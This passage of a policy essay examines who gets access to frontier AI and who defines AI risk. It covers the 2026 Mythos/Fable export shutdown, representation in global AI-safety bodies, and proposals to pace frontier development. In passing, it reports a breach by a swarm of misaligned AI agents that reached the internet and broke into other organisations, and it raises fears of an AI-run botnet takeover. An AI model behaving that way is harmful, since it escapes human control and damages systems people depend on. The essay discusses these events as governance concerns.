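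The dispute mattered less to foreign users than losing access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and observed that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, concluded that Britain had been wrong to put safety regulation ahead of building its own AI. India had reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons, and a restriction meant to keep a technology in few hands can give everyone else a reason to develop it.

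Some Americans also objected. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the move "simply cartoonish". The move also conflicted with the government's own programme for exporting American AI, which promises selected suppliers faster licence reviews when they sell complete AI systems to allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). That programme is the closest current policy comes to the sharing side of a nuclear-style bargain, and it depends on buyers believing that the supply will continue.

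According to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown, while ENISA was cut off. Other reports suggest that ENISA was still negotiating and had never used the model.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that there were about 100, which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of listed organisations could use the model again, so a French engineer at a listed American power company had access that a French power company did not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any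 time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said that his office had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed to satisfy him. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, so the practice was no longer confined to Anthropic.

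ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, a month after the Commission's new powers took effect and five months after the first American partners received the preview. The agency already had models from OpenAI, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its invitation-only arrangement with three levels of access that any qualifying security team could apply for.

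### Evidence, company choice and state power

The evidence about Mythos Preview justified some delay. A model that can find thousands of unknown flaws will help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to test and install repairs. But the flaws were in software used worldwide, so the evidence gave no reason to prefer an American bank to a German or Indian one.

That preference came mostly from Anthropic. The company may have had practical reasons, since it needed to work quickly with organisations it knew and could supervise, and many makers of widely used software are American. The project's repairs to common software also protected people who had never heard of it, including customers of the banks that were left out. These reasons explain the choice of Microsoft and the Linux Foundation better than the choice of JPMorganChase, whose early access mainly protected the bank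 and its customers.

The government introduced the division by nationality in June. Even on the government's own account of the danger, the division is hard to justify, because an American criminal could have used the weakness in Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. Officials used export controls because those were the powers they had, and export controls work by nationality. If officials suspected Chinese access, a ban on foreigners makes more sense, though it would still be far too broad. The later list was designed to favour American organisations.

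There is little doubt that premise 3 holds here. A judgement about danger gave Anthropic, and then the Commerce Secretary, the authority to decide who could use an important technology, and American organisations got it first. The critique is weaker if it blames safety expertise for all of this. Anthropic said in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair, transparent process laid down in law, and that this action did not follow such a process. But the company had spent two months telling governments that models like Mythos were a matter of national security, so it was probably not surprised when one of them agreed.

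### What the alternatives would have done

Premise 4 depends on what would otherwise have happened. "Open release" can mean selling access to anyone, as Anthropic did with its earlier models, or publishing the model's files for anyone to run.

If Anthropic had sold access to the model to everyone in April, banks in Mumbai and Frankfurt could have tested their systems as early as JPMorganChase. Criminals could have used it too, and without strong safeguards they would have needed only one unrepaired flaw. Anthropic reports that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, and a large bank can hire people for that work more easily than a district hospital can. Open sale would have ended the unequal access but might have made the harm more unequal.

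Publishing the files would have answered the complaint about unplugging, because no government can recall a copy that is already running in India. The main argument against publishing is that Anthropic could not have added better safeguards to those copies later or cut off an attacker. The case for publishing gets stronger as comparable models appear elsewhere, which Anthropic expected within six to twelve months of June, because secrecy then protects less but still disadvantages the people it excludes.

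Withholding the model from everyone would have treated outsiders more equally, but only Anthropic would have known how to find the flaws. Under a better version of this policy, Anthropic would have searched public software itself and reported the flaws to the maintainers, as it did for OpenBSD. Everyone would have received the repairs, and no bank would have had a head start. But this could not have covered the private code inside banks and power companies unless they agreed to share it.

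An international body might have granted access according to need. It could have given places to the central banks and emergency response teams of many countries, published its criteria and heard appeals. In April, Anthropic suggested something weaker, an independent organisation that would bring companies and public bodies together. No international body on AI had the power or staff to allocate access in time, so international allocation was not a real option that spring.

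As a more modest change, Anthropic could have let ENISA and India's cybersecurity agency test the model in April, on published criteria, without helping attackers. It had already let a British public institute do so, which shows that it could admit a foreign government body safely and early. Compared with that alternative, the way Anthropic and the White House rationed Mythos favoured organisations that were already ahead, for about five months in ENISA's case. Nobody has established how much harm the delay caused, or whether any excluded bank suffered an attack that early access would have prevented.

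Neither published criteria nor an international body would have prevented the loss of access in June. Mythos 5 belongs to an American company, and American export law covers every foreign user's access to it. A United Nations agency with its own account would have lost access that Friday evening along with everyone else. Only a commitment by the United States not to cut off certain users, or a copy of the model outside American control, could have preserved access.

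## Which countries take part in defining AI risk

A government can attend the important meetings about AI risk and still have little influence on what follows from them. India signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, nominated an expert to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic left India out of the first round of access to Mythos.

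Arguments about representation often conflate being present, being heard and having influence. A country is present when one of its officials or experts has a seat, is heard when the people writing the text have to consider what that person says, and has influence when the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose a Kenyan expert asks the writers of a risk report for a chapter on faked election recordings. Her name among the contributors would prove that she was present, and a written reply would prove that she was heard. To show that she had any power over the report, a researcher would have to compare the drafts before and after her comment, or find a rule that let her block publication. Most of the evidence concerns presence, because names are easy to publish and count.

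Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, uses the phrase "paradox of participation" to describe how institutions invite more people from poorer countries without giving them more control over money, agendas and decisions. She argues that mainstream discussion of AI governance neglects much of what those countries need to change, such as who owns the infrastructure, how companies price their technology and who sets technical standards. She wants people from the Global South to do more than comment. They could challenge arrangements that exclude them, explain how risks arise in local conditions, and propose alternatives such as alliances among southern countries.

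Png also warns against treating the Global South as a single bloc or a passive recipient of other people's rules. The region's governments disagree about AI, and newly independent countries helped shape international norms after the Second World War.

Her argument develops one she made earlier with two researchers at DeepMind. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) draw on decolonial theory, which studies how the inequalities of colonial rule outlast the empires that created them. An example would be a company that tests an unproven system in a country with weak privacy law before selling it in Europe. They propose that engineers examine the assumptions in their technical work, that powerful institutions learn from marginalized people as well as teach them ("reverse tutelage"), and that researchers build political and emotional ties across these divides. A safety institute in London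 might practise reverse tutelage by going to Nairobi to find out which failures matter there before designing a test.

The theory is more useful for deciding what to look for than for finding out when researchers are wrong. If poorer countries stay away, a critic can call it exclusion, and if they attend, the critic can say their presence legitimizes someone else's plan. To avoid this, critics have to say beforehand what would count as real influence. Control over the final text is a reasonable standard, and the main bodies publish enough about themselves for critics to apply it.

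### Who has joined since Bletchley

In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (2024) checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the statements from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of them. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in the Eastern European group. All 29 countries in the Western group had joined at least one.

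Only the seven members of the G7 had joined every initiative in the count. No other country could have, because the advisory body included a G7 statement that only members could sign. The count also leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it treats endorsing a finished text the same as writing it. The figure of 118 therefore measures absence from a set of forums that rich countries mostly created, though much of the discussion did take place in them.

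The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the General Assembly established in 2025, still used the figure in its first report in July 2026, although the summits alone had already made it out of date.

| Summit | Official name | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
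| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 89 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed |

Eighty-nine countries have signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Only 75 countries had belonged to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least 14 of the 89 must have been newcomers, including Bhutan and Ethiopia. The declaration is not binding, so the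 newcomers gained only a presence among the participating countries.

The national AI safety institutes are a much smaller group. Their international network began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. Kenya was the only African member, and neither China nor any Latin American country belonged. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute in 2025, so Kenya had joined a network of testing bodies without having one of its own. A member without an institute can attend meetings but depends on the other members for test results, and they depend on the companies for access to models.

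### Who writes the assessments

The summits produce short political statements. Expert reports give the detailed accounts of AI risk, and who controls the text varies a good deal from report to report.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the report, lists 29 countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. These are the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand, which signed at Seoul. The British government's 2023 invitation list therefore still largely determined who advised on the 2026 report. Three of the 29 countries are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three are Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

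Under the process as described, the nominees gave "technical feedback only", while the writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. Of the 33 writers who worked under Yoshua Bengio, the chair, about two thirds listed an institution in the United States or Britain, and one listed a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. None listed an institution in Africa, Latin America or India.

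The US government nominated nobody to the panel, but about a third of the writers worked at American institutions. These researchers do not represent the government, and several of them criticize the industry. Still, a country has more influence over how a report describes danger when its universities supply the writers than when its nominee can comment on the draft.

The Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for safety research, has a different balance of countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They don't break that total down by country, but they do list the institutions of the 14 steering committee members. Five work at Chinese organisations, four at American ones, three in Singapore and two in Canada. Nobody on the committee comes from an institution in Europe, India, Africa or Latin America, though the wider contributors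 include an official from India's technology ministry and Stephanie Kasaon, who also helped to write the African agenda. The committee fits a critique of control by the leading AI powers better than a critique of Western control, because Chinese institutions have the most seats.

The UN's scientific panel changed the pattern most. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* notes that China, Germany and the United States have two each. Twelve members are from Europe, twelve from Asia including the Middle East, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and Canada, and one from Australia. These counts use the country the UN lists beside each member's name, which may not be where the member works. For example, Tegawendé Bissyandé is listed under Burkina Faso but gave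 the University of Luxembourg as his affiliation when he co-wrote the African agenda.

Members of the UN panel serve as individuals and write its reports. African experts commented on the International AI Safety Report through three nominees, but they hold a fifth of the seats on the UN panel and share control of the text. This is a real gain if participation is judged by whether it can change a decision, although the only decision here is what a report contains. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and governments are free to ignore its findings.

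The three bodies also share some of the same people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the Singapore steering committee and leads the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and Leslie Teo of Singapore contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Two of the three lead writers in Singapore had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Sharing experienced people saves time and avoids needless contradictions, but it also makes the three bodies' agreement about a danger weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

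### What African governments emphasise

The African agenda proposes an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. It also calls for public education about AI and for policies that protect the human rights of people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms. According to the agenda, only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

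They group risks under headings from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which they call the gold standard in the field, but supply their own examples. In one, somebody used AI-altered audio clips to spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. In another, Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared the police would use the cameras against government critics. The danger in the Ugandan example comes from an African state, so giving governments more seats will not necessarily represent the people they watch.

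Official policy is mostly about growth. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued since 2023. They also studied AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union. The collection was too small and varied for statistical analysis, so they read every document in full and rated it by hand. They judged each strategy's overall tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how fully it specified institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

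Iluobe and Selvan rated all 13 national strategies high on development. On safety, they rated Morocco and Nigeria high; Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda medium to high; South Africa medium; and Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia low. Leaders' speeches were sometimes more enthusiastic than their governments' strategies. Ethiopia's speeches, for example, scored low on safety, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

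Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety, even though seven of the 13 strategies scored at least medium. Their distinction between "proximate" and "structural" safety explains why. A fair number of the documents discuss proximate safety, which covers disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. They contain very little about structural safety, which covers the concentration of power, the erosion of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals.

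This result depends partly on how Iluobe and Selvan separate structural from proximate concerns. They cite the discussion of "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms in Kenya's strategy as an example of proximate concerns, although both topics sound structural. They also thank people they met at an Effective Altruism conference for ideas, so some of their criteria may come from the community whose influence critics question. Critics still cannot easily dismiss the finding, because dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power are issues they raise themselves, and most of these governments rarely mention either.

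One explanation is that governments short of schools and electricity have more urgent priorities than AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete, because disinformation and job losses are already happening and because large technology companies influence which problems governments take up. A simpler reason may be that ministers who publish AI strategies are often addressing investors, and listing catastrophic risks will not help them attract data centres. The strategies are therefore good evidence of how governments present AI, but weaker evidence of what they would ask for in private negotiations. Even so, if African governments had had more power at the summits, they would probably have moved the agenda towards access, skills and growth, and only occasionally towards the concentration of power.

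### China's case for the United Nations

Chinese officials often complain that "small cliques" of allied countries make the rules for AI, and they call for the UN to take the central role. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with government backing, makes this case at length in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

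The study argues that no country can protect itself alone because AI crosses borders. Existing rules are fragmented, and countries have different needs and abilities. Some also seek an advantage through export controls, which it says create a "zero-sum" attitude that makes others less willing to cooperate. It argues that a framework centred on the UN would include every country and have enough authority to coordinate a response. The claim that no country can protect itself alone is close to what the Singapore Consensus concludes about shared risks. The study's criticism of export controls also serves the interests of China, their main target.

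The study's contributors include Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, a Brazilian university, an organisation of Arab states and several European academics. But everyone in the writing group belonged to a Chinese institution or to the World Internet Conference itself. The International AI Safety Report also involved wide consultation but was written by a much narrower group.

A UN-centred system would formally flatten the hierarchy, because the 118 absent countries would all have a seat, and China and Chad each have one vote in the General Assembly. Votes would not change who builds the technology. According to the UN panel's July report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. A flatter order would require China to accept UN decisions that constrained its own companies, and its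 willingness to do so has not yet been tested.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai and presented a new China-led body for cooperation on AI, aimed at the Global South. Emrys Schoemaker's *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026) describes it as one of several rival offers from that month. The UN had just held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded standards body based in the United States. The US government already led Pax Silica, a coalition that controls access to chips and critical minerals. Schoemaker fears that a country with little capacity can only "accept this patron or that one", and he recommends regional cooperation so that such countries can avoid this choice.

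For now, China's efforts appear to be adding a second dominant power more than making countries more equal. That can still help weaker countries. During the Cold War, non-aligned governments sometimes got better terms by dealing with both sides, and a government that can choose between American and Chinese AI suppliers has more bargaining power. But it would be bargaining over access to AI, while the United States and China decided what counted as safe.

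The two poles may largely agree about the dangers. A year later the same programme, again with Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh among its leaders, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Its title uses the term "frontier", the category of risk around which Britain had organised the Bletchley summit.

### Would equal seats weaken the science?

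Knowledge of frontier AI is even more concentrated than seats at summits. The UN panel's July report counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. If a panel gives every region its share of seats, it may have to leave out people who know more about how these models work than some of its members do.

But if a panel were chosen purely for that knowledge, many of its members would have to judge their own employers, because private companies produced 91% of the notable models. Four of the 40 members of the actual panel already hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

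Some knowledge of AI risk also comes from outside the places that build AI. The July report finds that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language, which safeguards designed elsewhere might miss. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, made the same argument when she and others launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises the argument as being that southern organisations can find risks in real use that laboratory tests do not reveal. This argument works for scams and medical advice, but it does little to help determine whether a model is hiding its intentions, because that research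 requires access to the model more than local knowledge.

Government control may be the more serious threat to the science. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes a trade-off between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports, which makes those reports harder to ignore, but each cycle takes six to seven years. During the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel ended up independent, with vague rules.

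Giving a stronger voice to the countries that wanted one could have slowed or politicised the panel's work. Their request was still understandable, since a government with no AI companies and few AI scientists has hardly any other way to influence a report. The need for expertise is a good reason to refuse each of 193 governments its own expert or a veto over the findings, but a much weaker reason to object to 40 individuals from many countries whom the UN chose after an open call.

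### Did wider membership change the agenda?

Inclusion can also lend legitimacy to an agenda that others have already set. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports on meetings with more than 500 participants and about 120 speakers. Their preliminary conclusions were that companies and governments from rich countries had captured the summits from Bletchley to Paris, and that the participation of Global South civil society was "largely symbolic". These are the judgements of people who felt excluded, and no measurement of influence accompanies them.

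The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition dropped all four as separate subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The writers explained that this would complement the work of the UN panel. The division of labour was reasonable, but it moved subjects that matter to many critics out of the report with the closest ties to the AI safety institutes. Bengio wrote that the change followed "extensive consultation", but did not say who had asked for it. If the organisers published the nominees' comments and the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, outsiders could see whether Kenya or Brazil had objected and how the writers responded.

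The UN panel's July report covers most of the topics the other report had dropped and adds more, with sections on languages, jobs, children's rights and countries' capacity to influence AI development. In September, the panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, the central concern of the narrow AI safety community. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief examined the Hugging Face breach and found that stopping it did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

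The breach two months earlier is enough to explain why the panel took up loss of control, though someone who suspects legitimation will point to Bengio, who was now co-chair and had warned about this danger for years. Experts from Nigeria or the Philippines had as much reason as anyone to ask whether such agents could attack systems in their own countries. The brief is evidence against the idea that only rich countries are interested in loss of control, and the panel took up the subject without abandoning its others.

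The summits offer a broader test, because they gained members while they were moving away from the word "safety". The order of events suggests that poorer countries did not cause this change. The host names a summit months before anyone signs its declaration, so the signatories in Paris cannot have caused France to replace "Safety" with "Action". Britain renamed its AI safety institute in the week of the Paris summit, and the United States renamed its own in June 2025. That December, the international network of institutes also removed "safety" from its title and became a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science. The network was still a small group of mostly rich countries, so it did not need wider membership to drop the word.

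Wider participation probably had more influence on what replaced it. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, one of which is "secure and trusted AI". Most of the others concern access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills, which is close to what African governments emphasise in their strategies. Vaishnaw had already written in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that safety in the Global South was closely tied to inclusion and that fair access to computing power and data was essential. But India is a very large country with its own technology industry, and its influence came from hosting the summit. A small country that signed at the end did not have the same opportunity.

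The change of subject also gave smaller countries little new authority. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Smaller countries got a broader statement of aims, but frontier AI companies took on no new legal duty towards them. Removing safety from the summit's title did not give these countries power, so the earlier focus on safety cannot have been the only obstacle.

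That February, the United States accepted wider participation in talks on AI but objected to a standing body in which more countries would help write the assessment. When the General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN (2026) press summary of the meeting. Euronews (2026) reported that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had said the panel would let countries engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. Little more than a week after the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which promised to spread the benefits of AI but imposed no obligations.

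## How AI safety can weaken existing hierarchies

Leading countries readily accept safety commitments that require nothing of them, as the United States did in New Delhi. Premise 4, the claim that AI safety favours states and firms already ahead, would be harder to defend if safety arguments also made them give something up. The best candidates are limits on how fast the leading companies develop AI, laws in the places where they sell it, demands from countries without frontier companies, and research that treats concentrated power as a danger in itself.

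### Slowing the leaders

In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. Only OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-4, so a pause would have held it back more than anyone else. One signatory, Elon Musk, was setting up a rival company at the time.

The idea came back in the summer of 2026, this time from inside the industry. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an appeal in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had a way to slow everyone at once.

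On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

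Whether such a plan narrows the gap between leaders and followers depends on what it slows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. Suppose one company's models score 100 on some measure, a rival's score 80, and both gain 20 points a year, so the rival is a year behind. If a rule halves both companies' speed, the gap stays at 20 points but the rival is now two years behind. If the rule halves speed only above 100, the rival reaches 100 after a year, when the leader is at 110, and the gap falls to 10 points.

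Amodei's plan was meant to preserve the American lead over China. He wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he asked Washington to tighten its controls on chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, argued that Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while wanting to widen the American lead first.

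The ministry had an obvious interest in saying this, but the text does support it. Other Chinese readers were less hostile. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written with Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment, Zhuang (2026) finds that much of China's technology and policy community doubted Amodei's motives or whether the plan could work, but did not reject the idea. Some influential people privately told Zhuang and Sheehan that they were interested in pacing. In November the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, and President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. China's own record of the meeting added little detail.

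At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further commitments: states should be free to go beyond the federal law in most areas, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both would disadvantage Anthropic in some way, and the one about state law is in tension with the draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress the month before.

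Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, whose organisation wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for a purely domestic slowdown to be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

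Lifland's argument is the clearest case of a safety argument aimed at the top of the hierarchy. Lifland starts from much the same fear as Amodei and concludes that the leader should give up some of its lead to get an agreement. Premise 4 therefore cannot be true of safety arguments in general.

It may still be true of the arguments that governments accept. The White House Accord that followed Amodei's first essay calls for controls and auditors but sets no limit on the pace of AI development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China, and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while asking for a slower race.

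### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to giving him the job. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they hinder it. Like Gyges, he rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because governments require their presence and back it with heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices, with the same skills as its staff and a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement is more like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

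The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, go further in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They propose a more radical answer, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Her argument begins with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for the hare only after he stops trusting the others. In AI, the stag is frontier development that is slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can take by racing ahead.

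Whether companies slow down together can depend on how much they trust one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of six companies, racing is worth 4, and slowing while another company races is worth nothing. Slowing is then the better bet only if the chance that all five others will also slow is above 40%. If a company thinks each of the others has an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance that all five will is about 33%, so it races. If it raises its estimate for each to 90%, the chance is about 59%, so it slows, even though its preferences haven't changed.

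Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need assurance more than coercion. Evaluators can supply part of it by checking who is keeping to the agreed pace. But evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds will not convince a rival, let alone a rival government. Someone all sides find credible has to witness the result.

The weakest step is the claim that this is a stag hunt. If a government thinks that reaching superintelligence alone would be worth 15, it will race even when it is certain that everyone else will slow down, so no witness can help. Landemore and Tang avoid this by assuming that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the government that holds it. Their solution therefore works only if leaders believe the warnings about loss of control. This is relevant to the critique because wider acceptance of a safety community's central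 fear would, in this case, make it easier to share power over AI.

A world assembly drawn in proportion to population would have a very different membership from the bodies that now define AI risk. Of 100 members, about 19 would come from Africa, 18 from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. They could also address how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, a question that experts cannot settle for them.

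A global citizens' assembly on AI would find it harder than a national one to get its recommendations adopted. When an Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law in 2017, Ireland had a parliament to call a referendum and voters to decide it. A global assembly on climate in 2021 reported to the UN's climate summit, where governments could ignore it, and they could ignore an assembly on AI too. Its members would also need somebody to explain frontier AI to them. If the same small network did all the briefing, the new members would hear about much the same dangers. Some members would also return home to governments that punish dissent.

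### Law in the places where companies sell

The European Union has no AI company that matches the American leaders, but those companies want its roughly 450 million people as customers. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding information, evaluating a model, restricting its sale and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

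The July breaches gave the Commission its first reason to use these powers. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how their models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision may be delayed until January and that the investigations would be the first live test of the rules for general-purpose models.

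The case matters for premise 4 because the EU's authority here rests on safety. Without that basis, a European official would have little standing to ask what happened during a private test in California. The duty to manage "systemic risk" arose partly from the concern with catastrophic harm that critics distrust, and it requires two of the most powerful AI companies to answer to a foreign government.

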